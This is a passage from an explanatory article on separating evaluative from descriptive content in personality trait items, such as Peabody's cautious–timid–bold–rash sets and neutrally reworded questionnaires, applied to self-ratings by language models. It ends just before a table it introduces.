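# Separating evaluative from descriptive content in trait items for language models

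## Why a trait score can mean two things

A trait item is a word or statement, such as "cautious" or "I pay attention to details", that a respondent or judge rates as a description of someone. Psychologists wrote such items for people, and researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots. The resulting scores are hard to interpret because most trait items combine a description of how someone acts with an evaluation of that behavior. Separating evaluative from descriptive content means working out how much of a score comes from the description and how much from the evaluation.

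In a hypothetical test, a developer asks two models to rate how well certain words describe them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well). Model A answers 5 for "cautious" and 1 for "rash", while Model B answers 3 for both. A's answers could mean that it holds back more than B and would, say, ask for confirmation before deleting a user's files where B would sometimes go ahead. But because "cautious" is a compliment and "rash" is a criticism, a model that merely favoured the better-sounding word would give the same answers, however it treated the files. Asking about these two words again can't show which explanation is right, since both predict the same ratings. Adding "timid" and "bold" can help, because in that pair the word for restraint is the less flattering one.

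### Description and evaluation

Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, introduce the distinction between description and evaluation with an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare. "This strawberry is sweet" describes the strawberry, while "This is a good strawberry" evaluates it. Statements about people usually do both. The descriptive content of a trait item is what it conveys about how someone acts, leaving aside whether that is good. Its evaluative content is how favourable or unfavourable it sounds. In *Approach-Avoidance Values of Target-Directed Behaviours Elicited by Target-Traits*, Peeters, Cornelissen and Pandelaere (2003) give not cheating as an example of the descriptive part of "honest", and treat the positive feeling that goes with such behaviour as the evaluative part.

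Whether a trait is good depends on whom it affects. An honest customs officer is bad for a smuggler, as Peeters and colleagues point out, so when psychologists call a trait good, they usually mean good for people in general. Even then, a trait can benefit the person who has it, as competence does, or everyone who deals with that person, as generosity does. A single scale from good to bad merges these two kinds of benefit.

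The evaluative part is too large to ignore. In *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception*, Peabody (1970) re-examined the evidence on how judgements of different traits vary together and concluded that evaluative and descriptive relations were comparably important.

Researchers measure an item's evaluative content by asking judges to rate how good it is to have the characteristic the item names. These are called desirability ratings, and the item's value is their average across several judges. Saucier and colleagues note that these averages predict self-ratings well, especially the average self-rating of a sample.

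Language models can judge how desirable a statement is. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 100 questionnaire statements from 1 to 9 for how desirable each would be in an adult. The two models' average ratings correlated at .993, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The models agreed closely, but two models with similar training could share the same mistakes. It is also unclear how far ratings made for an adult apply to an assistant. For example, many people would like a friend to be bold but would be less keen on boldness in a program with access to their bank account.

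### From answers to scores

Most personality questionnaires use an agree–disagree scale, also called a Likert scale. The respondent reads a statement such as "I think before I act" and picks a number, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score for a trait is the average of the answers to several statements.

Some of those statements are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them lowers the trait score. "I act without thinking" would be reverse-keyed in a measure of caution. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4 and higher numbers always mean more caution.

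Tests include reverse-keyed items mainly to counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. A respondent who answers 4 to everything gets a 4 on "I think before I act" and, after reverse-scoring, a 2 on "I act without thinking". The average is 3, the midpoint, so the bias cancels out. A preference for good-sounding answers does not cancel out. Someone with that preference gives 5 to the flattering statement and 1 to the unflattering one. Reverse-scoring turns the 1 into a 5, so the caution score is 5.

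In *Response Biases*, Newsom (2025) lists agreement bias and social desirability as separate problems and notes that both are systematic rather than random, so they may not affect reliability at all. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, while validity is whether the instrument measures what it was intended to measure. A model that picks the flattering word every time is perfectly consistent, even if its score isn't a valid measure of the trait.

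### Desirable items, desirable answers and good conduct

The word "desirability" covers several things that are easy to confuse. Item desirability is a property of the wording, so judges can rate "I keep my promises" as highly desirable before anyone has answered it. Desirable responding is a respondent's tendency to choose answers that sound good. Good character here means conduct, in this case that the respondent does keep promises. A habitual self-flatterer and a reliable friend may both strongly agree with the statement and get the same score of five.

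Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, explain how the item and the respondent combine, using two imaginary people with the same level of extraversion. Jill Fair answers only according to the behaviour that an item describes. Jack Enhancer also takes account of how popular the answer seems. Where an item gives no hint of popularity, the two answer alike. A simple formula expresses the idea:

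rating = t + b × d

Here t is the rating that the respondent's behaviour alone would warrant, d is the item's desirability (zero for a neutral item, negative for an unfavourable one), and b is the respondent's tendency towards desirable answers. Suppose t is 3 for both people, b is 0 for Jill and 0.5 for Jack, and "I make friends easily" has a d of 2. Jill answers 3 and Jack answers 4. On a neutral item both answer 3. On an unfavourable reverse-keyed item with a d of −2, Jack answers 2, which becomes 4 after the subtraction, so he again scores as more extraverted than Jill.

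Bäckström and Björklund tested one consequence of this account on three Swedish-language questionnaires, with between 878 and 1,698 respondents each. If some people lean towards popular answers, items with higher average ratings should also be more closely related to scales of desirable responding. They were, with moderate correlations across items of between .22 and .51.

Distinguishing a flattering self-description from a deserved one requires information from outside the questionnaire. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) filmed 201 people doing 17 short tasks, such as telling a joke. Participants rated their own film and those of four other people, and the same four judges rated every participant. The researchers measured how favourable each self-rating remained after allowing for how favourably the person rated others and how favourably others rated the person. This leftover favourability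 predicted people's ratings of their own intelligence as well as their test results did, but correcting for it did not make those ratings more accurate.

Older attempts at correction had similar problems. Psychologists wrote special scales to detect desirable responding, with items such as "My first impressions about people are always right". *The Self-Report Method* explains that this item measures a readiness to claim desirable but unlikely qualities and has little to do with skill at judging people. If such scales measured only that readiness, removing it statistically should bring self-ratings closer to other people's ratings. Leising and colleagues report that in earlier studies the agreement often fell considerably. A likely reason is that people who score high on these scales do behave somewhat better, so the correction removes accurate information along with exaggeration. Some studies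 did find an improvement, and the dispute is unresolved.

Recent work tends to treat desirable responding as partly a lasting feature of the person. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* tested two small groups of army officer trainees when they applied and again three years later. The trainees generally gave more desirable answers as applicants, but their rank order stayed largely the same. Perinelli (2026), in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability*, followed 2,648 Dutch adults over six yearly surveys and also found a very stable rank order, along with links to other personality traits and to job satisfaction. But stability alone is weak evidence of good conduct, since a habit of self-flattery can also be stable. The respondents also reported their own job satisfaction, so the same habit could explain some of that link.

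### When all the traits rise together

Desirable responding also affects the relations between traits. The usual framework here is the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists have found repeatedly in ratings of people. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, give the pair of words most typical of each:

| Trait | Typical pair of words |
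|---|---|
| Surgency (now usually extraversion) | bold – timid |
| Agreeableness | warm – cold |
| Conscientiousness | thorough – careless |
| Emotional stability | relaxed – tense |
| Intellect (often called openness) | intelligent – unintelligent |

The first word in each pair is the more favourable one. Saucier and colleagues remark that one could easily see the Big Five as "five ways of doing one thing", namely judging people.

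The Big Five came out of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many items. If people who call themselves thorough also tend to call themselves tidy and punctual, the method groups the three words on one factor. The result depends partly on how the analyst places the dimensions. Peabody and Goldberg found versions of the Big Five in seven sets of ratings on 57 pairs of opposite adjectives. They could also convert the three largest factors into one dimension of general evaluation and two descriptive dimensions, much as a sailor can give a position by north and east or by north-east and north-west. Both versions fit the same ratings, so finding the Big Five does not show that the ratings are free of evaluation.

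A general evaluative factor is a single dimension, from good to bad, that makes scores on different traits rise and fall together. For example, one respondent may claim to be warm, thorough and relaxed while another claims less of each, with similar differences across the whole questionnaire. How large the factor appears depends partly on who is being described. When Peabody and Goldberg's students described both peers they liked and peers they disliked, the agreeableness factor accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 9 to 13 per cent when they described only themselves, only liked peers or only disliked peers. An evaluative factor may likewise be hard to detect in a sample made up entirely of polished commercial assistants.

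*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 25 models' answers to 240 items. One of the five factors, a broad "good assistant" factor, drew on 11 of the 12 themes the researchers started with. Another, guardedness, was almost unrelated to the rest, so the answers did not reduce to a single dimension. Self-ratings alone cannot show whether models that score high on the broad factor are better assistants or only describe themselves that way.

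This bears on discriminant validity, the evidence that measures of different traits measure different things. If a caution scale and a warmth scale rank 25 models in nearly the same order, a researcher has some reason to suspect that both scales are measuring the same thing. Leising and colleagues explain that, in people, two scales open to the same bias will correlate even when the traits themselves do not. In the formula above, b enters both scores. The model study also shows that scores can be consistent between runs even when two question formats disagree. Scores barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least .965, yet direct statements and short scenarios on the same themes put the models in unrelated orders.

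### What is different about a language model

In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use trait words for systematic patterns in a model's output and make no claim about an inner life. "Cautious" is best read that way here. A model's answer depends on the prompt (its input text) and usually on chance, because the program often samples each next word from a range of likely ones. Well-known questionnaires may also be in the training text, in which case a model can reproduce a familiar pattern of answers.

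A base model has learned only to continue text. Given "I am a cautious person" and a five-point scale, it produces a plausible continuation, such as the answer a person might give on a form. Post-training, which often uses people's judgements of the model's answers, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Most tests use post-trained models because those are the ones the public uses. Post-training could lead to a high caution score in two ways. It may lead a model to check before deleting files, and it may also lead it to describe itself in terms that people approve of.

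Some researchers measure a trait from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, instead of asking the model for ratings. They use contrastive prompts, a pair of instructions that ask the model to show a trait and to show its opposite, such as "Answer as a cautious assistant" and "Answer as a rash assistant". The difference between the average activations under the two prompts is a trait direction, and researchers can check how far a new answer lies along it. This method has the same problem as ratings because the two prompts differ in favourability as well as restraint, and the direction may reflect both.

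### What remains at equal desirability

The evidence has to answer whether differences between traits, and differences between models, remain when desirability is held constant. The formula shows why these are separate matters. For two models answering the same item, the gap between their ratings is

(t of A − t of B) + (b of A − b of B) × d

If both models lean equally towards desirable answers, the second part is zero and their order on the trait is still correct, even though both scores are inflated. When we compare two traits in one model, b is the same for both and the distortion comes from the items. For example, a model may rate itself higher on "thorough" than on "talkative" only because "thorough" is more of a compliment.

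In the developer's case, suppose "cautious" has a d of 2 and "rash" has a d of −2. Model A's ratings of 5 and 1 fit a restrained model with no lean towards desirable answers, whose t is 5 on "cautious" and 1 on "rash". They fit a moderately restrained model equally well, with a t of 3 on both words and a b of 1. On neutral items about restraint, the restrained model would still differ from model B, while the moderately restrained model would match it.

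A gap in trait scores that disappears on neutral items can still have more than one explanation. Saucier and colleagues warn that removing desirability from ratings of people takes away "important substance, not just style". A model could be careful, honest and patient all at once, and a comparison that holds desirability constant might miss much of that. To find out, someone other than the model would have to rate what it does.

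## Judgements of people: trait words in sets of four

Psychologists studying how people judge one another met this problem long before language models existed. In a trait-inference study, a judge is told one trait of an imaginary person, such as "cautious", and rates how likely that person is to have other traits. Researchers commonly took the results to mean that people see others mainly in terms of good and bad. The psychologist Dean Peabody questioned this emphasis on evaluation in a 1967 monograph.

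If judges expect a cautious person to be thorough rather than careless, they may be reasoning from favourability or from restraint. Asking whether a cautious person is likely to be bold or timid is more informative. Judges who go by favourability should choose "bold", because "cautious" and "bold" are both compliments, while judges who go by restraint should choose "timid".

### Choosing the words

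A four-term set crosses two opposite ways of acting with a favourable and an unfavourable name for each:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | cautious | timid |
| Going ahead | bold | rash |

An ordinary personality scale would run from "cautious" to "rash" or from "bold" to "timid". Saucier and colleagues point out that such a scale mixes description with evaluation. In the four-term set, terms in the same column differ mainly in description, and terms in the same row differ mainly in evaluation.

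Peabody selected trait adjectives from those he could balance in this way. Another of his contrasts put "thrifty" and "stingy" against "generous" and "extravagant". Judges saw one adjective at a time and rated what else was likely to be true of a person with that trait, on scales between two opposite adjectives. Later additions brought the project to 120 adjectives and 55 scales, or 6,600 questions. Peabody and Goldberg report that between 10 and 20 judges answered each one.

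Factor analysis of balanced words repeatedly produced two descriptive dimensions. One, assertive versus unassertive, has "bold" and "rash" at one end and "cautious" and "timid" at the other. The other, tight versus loose, separates people who control their money and impulses from people who don't. Neither dimension would have appeared if judges had reasoned from favourability alone, because each has compliments and criticisms at both ends.

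### The arithmetic of a set

A four-term set can also provide scores for a single respondent. Let c, t, b and r be the ratings of "cautious", "timid", "bold" and "rash". (The t and b of the earlier formula meant something else.) The description score compares the words for holding back with the words for going ahead, and the evaluation score compares the compliments with the criticisms:

D = (c + t − b − r) / 4

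E = (c + b − t − r) / 4

Four ratings allow two more quantities:

agreement level = (c + t + b + r) / 4

remainder = (c + r − t − b) / 4

The agreement level is the average rating, which rises with acquiescence. D and E each add two ratings and subtract two, so acquiescence cancels out.

Here are two invented models that have rated themselves from 1 to 7:

| | Cautious | Timid | Bold | Rash | D | E | Cautious minus rash |
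|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Model Q | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |

A scale from "cautious" to "rash" would give the two models the same score. The difference c − r equals 2D + 2E, so a large D and a small E can give the same result as a small D and a large E. Model P rates itself high on both favorable words, although they describe opposite ways of acting, and low on both unfavorable ones. Its ratings average 4 for holding back and 3 for going ahead. Model Q's averages are 5 and 2, so it rates itself as restrained much more clearly than Model P does.

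The 1-to-7 scale does limit the sizes of D and E, which cannot add up to more than 3 because no two ratings can differ by more than 6. If Model P has an E of 2, its D can't exceed 1, however restrained the model may be. A small D is therefore weaker evidence of moderate behaviour when E is large than when E is small.

The remainder helps identify words that do not fit the pattern, such as those more or less extreme than the rest of the set. Suppose a respondent would give 5 to each compliment and 3 to each criticism, so that D is 0 and E is 1. If "rash" is a much stronger word than "timid", the respondent may give it a 1 instead. The remainder then falls from 0 to −0.5, while E rises to 1.5 and D rises to 0.5, which makes a respondent with no tendency either way look slightly restrained. An odd rating shifts all four quantities by a quarter of its error, so a remainder far from zero is a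 warning that D and E may be off too.

The warning doesn't show which word is at fault, since a rating for "timid" that was two points too high would have produced the same −0.5. Comparing models helps a little. If the remainder is about the same for every model, the wording is the likely cause, and the shared error cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's D from another's. A remainder that varies between models is harder to attribute to the wording.

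A remainder of zero does not guarantee a balanced set either. Suppose judges rate the desirability of the four words, where 0 is neutral, at 2 for "cautious", −1 for "timid", 1 for "bold" and −2 for "rash". A respondent whose ratings shift by one point for each point of desirability gains (2 − 1 − 1 + 2) / 4, or 0.5, on D just from favouring desirable words, while the remainder stays at zero. Only desirability ratings for the words themselves would reveal the imbalance.

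A single set is also a noisy measure. If each rating varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between two models' D scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The gap of 1 between Models P and Q could then easily be due to chance. With 14 sets, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.2, and the same gap would be convincing.

### How much description matters

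Rosenberg and Olshan responded to Peabody's emphasis on description by arguing that people have a strong tendency to infer traits that match the first one in favourability. Felipe published further evidence on the question. Peabody considered both sets of results in his 1970 reappraisal and found that evaluative and descriptive relations were comparably important across many traits. He also concluded that description influences judgement more than evaluation does when two traits are closely related in description, as "cautious" and "timid" are, and that descriptive effects become stronger when judges combine several traits into one impression.

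The two sides were therefore closer than they may seem. Evaluation can dominate when description gives a judge little information, for instance in guessing whether a cautious person is also witty. An experiment full of such pairs would make people look preoccupied with good and bad. An experiment built from four-term sets, where the descriptive relations are strong by design, would tend to do the opposite. Neither experiment gives a fixed percentage for how much of trait judgement is evaluative.

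In *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, Peabody (1968) had Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judge Filipinos, Chinese, Americans and Japanese on 14 pairs of balanced scales. The two groups tended to agree about what qualities each other had but disagree about how good those qualities were. Both groups described the Chinese as tight and unassertive, for example, and the Japanese as tight and assertive. With ordinary scales, if one group had said "thrifty" and the other "stingy", this would have counted simply as disagreement.

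The study is evidence that people can agree on a description while they disagree about its merits. But these descriptions were stereotypes, and two groups can share a false one, so their agreement is not evidence that the description was accurate.

### What remains without evaluation

The early studies used hand-picked words, so the two descriptive dimensions may have come from the selection. Peabody (1987), in *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, took a broader sample. He sorted 571 trait words into categories of similar meaning and chose 57 pairs of opposites to represent them, this time without requiring balance. When judges rated the words for similarity of meaning, three factors accounted for 70 per cent of the variation.

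In later work with these 57 pairs, Peabody and Goldberg drew two circles, one above the other, with the favourable words around the upper circle and the unfavourable words around the lower one. Height represents evaluation, and position around each circle represents the two descriptive dimensions, which were again tight–loose and assertive–unassertive.

Saucier and colleagues used 435 English and 430 German adjectives, on which several hundred people in each language had rated themselves and people they knew. For each person rated, the researchers removed the part of the answers that the words' desirability ratings could predict, then factor-analysed what was left. Both languages produced two broad factors. The American factors closely matched Peabody's two dimensions, while the German ones lay about halfway between them on the same circle. The two languages therefore share the circle, and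 the choice of axes is partly a matter of convenience.

They went on to build eight adjective scales, one for each eighth of the circle, and balanced each by mixing favourable and unfavourable words. On a desirability scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, the averages ran from 5.04 to 5.27. Typical Big Five scales average between 6 and 8 at the favourable end. In a sample of 636 sets of ratings, the researchers then checked how well the eight balanced scales together could predict each of the Big Five, where 1 would be perfect prediction:

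| Big Five trait | Correlation with the balanced scales combined |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .87 |
| Conscientiousness | .71 |
| Agreeableness | .68 |
| Emotional stability | .51 |
| Intellect | .26 |

How much of a trait remains when desirability is held equal therefore depends heavily on the trait. Nearly all of extraversion remains, because English has approving and disapproving words for both talkative and quiet people. Intellect mostly disappears, partly because its components point in different directions on the circle (creative people came out as looser than clever ones) and cancel when combined. If a test of models found no difference in intellect on balanced words, that would be weak evidence about their intellect.

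Balanced scales did prove more accurate, if agreement between observers is a fair measure of accuracy. Saucier and colleagues compared the self-ratings of 361 Germans with ratings of each person by an acquaintance. The average correlation was .56 for short balanced word sets, .52 for the Big Five and .44 for words chosen to represent general evaluation. After a correction for unreliability, which was greater in the balanced sets, the average was .86 for those sets and .64 for the Big Five. The correction is probably too large, since it put two of the balanced sets at 1.00, and the researchers advise caution. The participants also chose their own acquaintances, who presumably liked them. That would narrow the range of evaluations and could lower agreement on the evaluative words.

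The original example set is not perfectly balanced in this research. In Peabody and Goldberg's averages over seven sets of ratings, the cautious–rash pair had a loading (the strength of a scale's link to a dimension) of .32 on evaluation, and the bold–timid pair had a loading of .17. This is roughly the two-to-one imbalance of the invented desirability figures above, where favouring compliments raised D by a third as much as it raised E. If models use the words as people do, and if E comes entirely from favouring compliments, the researcher should subtract a third of E from D. Model Q's description score would then drop from 1.5 to about 1.2 and Model P's from 0.5 to about −0.2. The gap between the models would widen, and Model P would no longer look restrained. Both assumptions are large, but the example shows why a researcher should measure the balance of a set before relying on it.

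### Words that have no counterpart

The 1967 study left out words that Peabody could not balance, especially those for achievement and affiliation, such as "hard-working" and "friendly". He returned to them in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984). Ten undergraduates made inferences from 120 traits (90 old and 30 new) on 55 scales (40 old and 15 new). Analysing the traits produced three larger descriptive dimensions. Analysing the scales produced factors that mixed description with evaluation, but Peabody could still rotate them into general evaluation plus the descriptive dimensions.

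This is a weaker control than a four-term set, where the words themselves provide the comparison and anyone can check the sums. With unbalanced words, the analyst has to use statistics to decide which dimension is evaluation. Saucier and colleagues warn that treating the largest factor as evaluation tends to include some descriptive content. For instance, if most of the favourable words in a list are about kindness, "evaluation" will be partly kindness.

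"Honest", for example, is difficult to fit into a set of four. An obvious candidate for an unflattering word for an honest person is "indiscreet", which suggests the set "frank", "indiscreet", "discreet" and "secretive". But this set measures how much someone discloses. A discreet assistant that keeps one user's data from another is not being dishonest, and a frank one can still make things up. The set is nonetheless well made by Peabody and Goldberg's figures. "Frank" and "indiscreet" are close together on the descriptive circle, 25 degrees apart, and the two pairs have similar evaluation loadings of .30 and .24, although the position of the frank–secretive pair varied between data sets. The words that mean honesty (honest, moral, fair) formed a small factor of their own when judges compared meanings, but merged into agreeableness and conscientiousness in ratings of actual people.

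The same happens with "cruel". The approving words closest to it are ones like "tough" and "firm", and the disapproving words closest to "kind" include "soft". A set balanced with these words can distinguish a lenient teacher from a strict one, but it measures strictness rather than cruelty. Being cruel means causing suffering without good reason, and English has no approving word for that.

The same substitution occurs more broadly in Saucier and colleagues' own scales. Warmth versus coldness is strongly evaluative, and they obtained a neutral axis in that region only by combining it with a second trait, orderliness. The loose end of the axis includes "affectionate", "disorganized" and "illogical", and the tight end includes "cold", "thorough" and "efficient". The axis is neutral because being warm and messy is about as good as being cold and orderly. It is a real dimension of personality,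 but a model's position on it would not show whether the model is warm.

The researchers accept that some traits probably have no neutral measure. To study such a trait, they suggest adding one or more evaluative scales back alongside the balanced ones. A developer who wants to know whether a model is honest would therefore accept an evaluative word and look for evidence in the model's conduct to support the score. Another possibility is to replace single adjectives with whole statements, rewritten in more neutral language.

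### Is timid only more cautious?

One objection applies even to a well-balanced set: its words may differ in degree. A timid person, for example, may simply be more cautious than a cautious one. The four words would then mark points along one line, from rash through bold and cautious to timid, and people would praise the middle and criticise the ends. In that case, E would not measure a preference for compliments.

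This example uses invented numbers to show the scope of the objection. Suppose rash, bold, cautious and timid are at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale of restraint. Each rating starts at 7 and drops by 1.5 for every unit between the word's position and the respondent's own, and how nice the word sounds has no effect.

| Respondent's position | Cautious | Timid | Bold | Rash | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
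| 0 (moderate) | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 (restrained) | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 (very restrained) | 5.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 0 |

None of these respondents favours compliments, yet two of them have a positive E. The evaluation score can therefore reflect moderation, which a researcher may mistake for self-flattery. D rises with restraint in every row, so this objection does not undermine the comparison that matters most for a trait score.

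There are two reasons to doubt that amount alone explains how real words behave. The first comes from the Philippine judgements. In the table, moving from restrained to very restrained lowers E by 0.75 and raises D by 0.75. If one group's "stingy" had meant only "thriftier than thrifty", the disagreement about evaluation should have come with a similar disagreement about description, but the groups tended to agree about description.

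The second reason is that "timid" and "cautious" differ in kind. They lie 45 degrees apart on Peabody and Goldberg's circle, where 0 means the same descriptive direction and 90 means unrelated ones. "Cautious" is closer to the tight end of tight–loose, and "timid" is closer to the unassertive end of the other dimension. Ordinary usage supports this. A cautious climber checks the rope, while a timid one may be too shy to ask who should check it. The French moralist La Bruyère, quoted by Saucier and colleagues, observed in 1688 that every vice claims some resemblance to a virtue, but traits that resemble each other can still differ in more than degree.

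This second answer has a drawback if the two words for holding back describe partly different things. D is then an average of two closely related traits, and two models could get the same D in different ways. One might hold back from risk and the other from contradicting people. Researchers can reduce both problems when they choose the words. Judges could rate how much restraint each word implies and of what sort, as well as how desirable it is. Researchers could then choose favourable and unfavourable words that match in the amount and sort of restraint. That would leave fewer usable sets, and perhaps none for some traits.

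### Trait words as social value

A more radical criticism is that trait words were never mainly descriptions. The French psychologists Beauvois and Dubois hold that a trait word conveys a person's value to others, including how others can or should treat that person. Peeters and colleagues summarise the evidence for this view, which is that people associate "honest" with being trusted at least as closely as with not cheating, and widely agree on which treatment goes with which trait. For "stingy", the treatment includes lending the person no money and trying to change him or her.

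*Are Some Rabbits More Competent and Warm Than Others?*, a set of three studies from this school, asked students to give psychological descriptions of pet rabbits. The descriptions produced two dimensions like those psychologists usually find in descriptions of people. Information about the rabbits' social value, meaning how likeable and how useful they were, was enough to produce both dimensions. If the dimensions appear without a human personality behind them, their appearance in ratings of people does not prove that the raters have detected two real features of personality, and the same caution applies to ratings of chatbots.

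But trait words may still convey more than value, even if information about value is enough to produce such ratings. The rabbit studies also used dimensions that were already evaluative, since warmth and competence each have a good end and a bad end, whereas Peabody's dimensions have compliments and criticisms at both ends. Anyone explaining Peabody's dimensions by value alone would have to say why judges group "thrifty" with "stingy", when people welcome the first quality and avoid the second.

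Peeters and colleagues think the two views are compatible and tried to connect them. They took 22 traits and 66 ways people might respond to someone with those traits. Twelve judges rated whether each response implied approaching the person or avoiding them. Responses to a trait depended on whether it benefits others and had no systematic link to whether it benefits its owner. But when a speaker merely described somebody with a favourable word, judges expected approach whether the trait benefits others or its owner. Calling someone competent sounds friendly, even if competence itself gives others no reason to approach them.

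The same distinction affects four-term sets. E would mostly concern benefit to others in a set about generosity, but benefit to the person who has the trait in a set about diligence, so its average over both sets would be hard to interpret.

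## Human questionnaires rewritten in neutral language

Peabody's method requires sets of four terms, and English often lacks a word to complete a set. Whole statements are more flexible, because a writer can reword phrases until the statement sounds neither good nor bad. The Swedish psychologists Martin Bäckström and Fredrik Björklund, who invented Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, offer this as a simpler alternative to Peabody's method.

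Neutral rewording means rewriting an item so that it is less clear which answer looks better. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2020), "Like order" becomes "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", which sounds less like a virtue, and "Avoid contact with others" becomes "Feel at ease even with being alone", which sounds less like a fault.

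In the earlier formula, rating = t + b × d, b is the respondent's tendency towards desirable answers and d is the item's desirability. Older corrections tried to estimate b and subtract its effect. Rewording instead brings d closer to zero, and if d reached zero, b would no longer affect the rating.

### Finding and rewriting the items

Researchers start with the average answer to each item in a large sample. Bäckström and Björklund call an item popular if its average, after reverse-scoring, is above the midpoint of the scale. In their Swedish sample, the items of one standard questionnaire averaged 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, where the midpoint is 2. The further an item's average is from the midpoint, the more likely the item is to sound good or bad.

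Popularity is easy to calculate from any large set of existing answers, but it is only a rough sign of desirability. In the 2020 study, 50 students rated how desirable it would be to have the characteristic in each item. Among the ordinary items, these ratings correlated .67 with popularity, so popularity accounted for a little under half of the variation in desirability. An item can also have a high average because nearly everyone does what it describes. For example, most people would agree with "I lock my front door at night", but few would do so to make a good impression.

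The researchers next rewrite the popular items without changing the trait each one measures or the direction of scoring. Judges then rate the desirability of the old and new versions, and a new sample of respondents answers both. The researchers check whether the new items still form consistent scales, whether those scales agree with the old ones, and whether scores on different traits are less closely related than before.

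Bäckström and Björklund tested whether untrained people could rewrite items in neutral language. They gave 70 psychology students 15 minutes to rewrite ten items each. The instructions suggested replacing flattering adjectives with less flattering ones, and gave the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others". The students produced 700 items, of which 607 were unique and usable. When 72 other students rated these for desirability, only 288 were clearly less desirable than the originals. Rewriting is quick, but more than half of the usable attempts failed, so the desirability ratings are an essential part of the method.

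The researchers drew 99 of the successful items at random and gave them to 127 people, along with 50 original items. They then built five scales of eight items each, choosing items with averages near the midpoint and dropping those that fitted their scale worst.

| | Original items | Students' items |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the five scales | .27 | .09 |
| Variation explained by the largest single dimension | 27.8% | 19.8% |
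| Reliability of the scales | .70 to .88 | .52 to .85 |
| Average correlation with a self-deception scale | .43 | .24 |
| Average correlation with an impression-management scale | .28 | .18 |

The last two rows concern scales of desirable responding. Self-deception is sincerely seeing oneself too favorably, while impression management is trying to look good to others.

The drop from .27 to .09 overstates how independent the traits became, because some of the new correlations were negative and cancelled positive ones in the average. If we ignore the signs, the average size of the published correlations falls from .27 to about .18. A general evaluative factor should make all the correlations positive, so the change of sign is still evidence that this factor shrank. Lower reliability alone would have reduced .27 only to about .23.

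Emotional stability was an exception, as its correlation with the self-deception scale rose from .58 to .66 after rewording. The new items may still have favoured people who like to look good, or the self-deception scale may partly measure calmness.

### The general factor

The Lund University group later wrote more careful inventories. *The NB5I* (Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues, 2023) presents one with 120 neutral items, divided among the Big Five and their narrower components, called facets. Reliability is no longer a weakness, since Bäckström and Björklund report values close to .90 for the five main scales.

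On a desirability scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, the original items in the 2020 study averaged 6.55 and the neutral Swedish items averaged 5.67. Rewording therefore moved the average a little over halfway to neutral. The change varied across facets. Items about striving for achievement dropped 1.64 points, while items about anxiety rose only 0.37 and remained clearly undesirable, since it is hard to make being anxious sound as good as being calm.

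Bäckström and Björklund then tested for a general factor by comparing how well two statistical models fit the answers. The simpler model had five unrelated traits, and the other added a general factor above them. The table gives each model's fit, where 1 is perfect. The researchers treated an improvement in fit of more than .02 as substantial.

| Questionnaire | Five unrelated traits | General factor added | Gain |
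|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, English | .862 | .875 | .013 |
| Neutral, Swedish | .844 | .850 | .006 |
| BFI-2 (a standard 60-item questionnaire) | .722 | .835 | .113 |
| 50 least popular items of a standard questionnaire | .852 | .914 | .062 |
| 50 most popular items of the same questionnaire | .817 | .942 | .125 |

The last two rows show the two halves of a questionnaire answered by 6,044 Swedish respondents. Both halves measured the same five traits, but the general factor improved the fit twice as much for the popular half. The less popular half started with about the same fit as the neutral questionnaires and gained far more, so having less room to improve does not by itself explain why the neutral questionnaires gained so little.

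The neutral traits still overlapped somewhat. Letting each facet relate to an extra factor by a different amount raised the fit of the English version from .862 to .910. But requiring every facet to relate to it equally, as a uniform preference for good-sounding answers would imply, gave a gain of only .007. The remaining overlap therefore does not look like a single dimension from good to bad.

Bäckström and Björklund (2016), in *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?*, changed the wording in both directions, which gives stronger evidence about what causes the general factor. They found a robust general factor in a standard questionnaire and an unreliable one in a neutral version. When they made the neutral items evaluative again, the general factor came back. There would be little reason to expect this if the neutral items were merely clumsy and measured everything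 badly.

### Predicting other things

Making a scale neutral can also make it useless, so researchers need to check whether neutral scores still predict anything. In *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2014) compared how well an original and a neutral questionnaire predicted three sets of self-reported behaviours. The two versions did about equally well, even though the original had an advantage. Respondents who favour good-sounding answers tend to claim both desirable traits and desirable behaviours, which makes the original version's scores more predictive. Consistent with this, the original version's predictions depended more on how desirable the behaviours were.

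The 2020 study compared the neutral English questionnaire with the BFI-2 in 249 people. It used two outcomes that are themselves highly evaluative, core self-evaluation (a person's basic sense of worth and competence) and life satisfaction (how content the person is with life overall). The table shows how each trait correlates with these outcomes.

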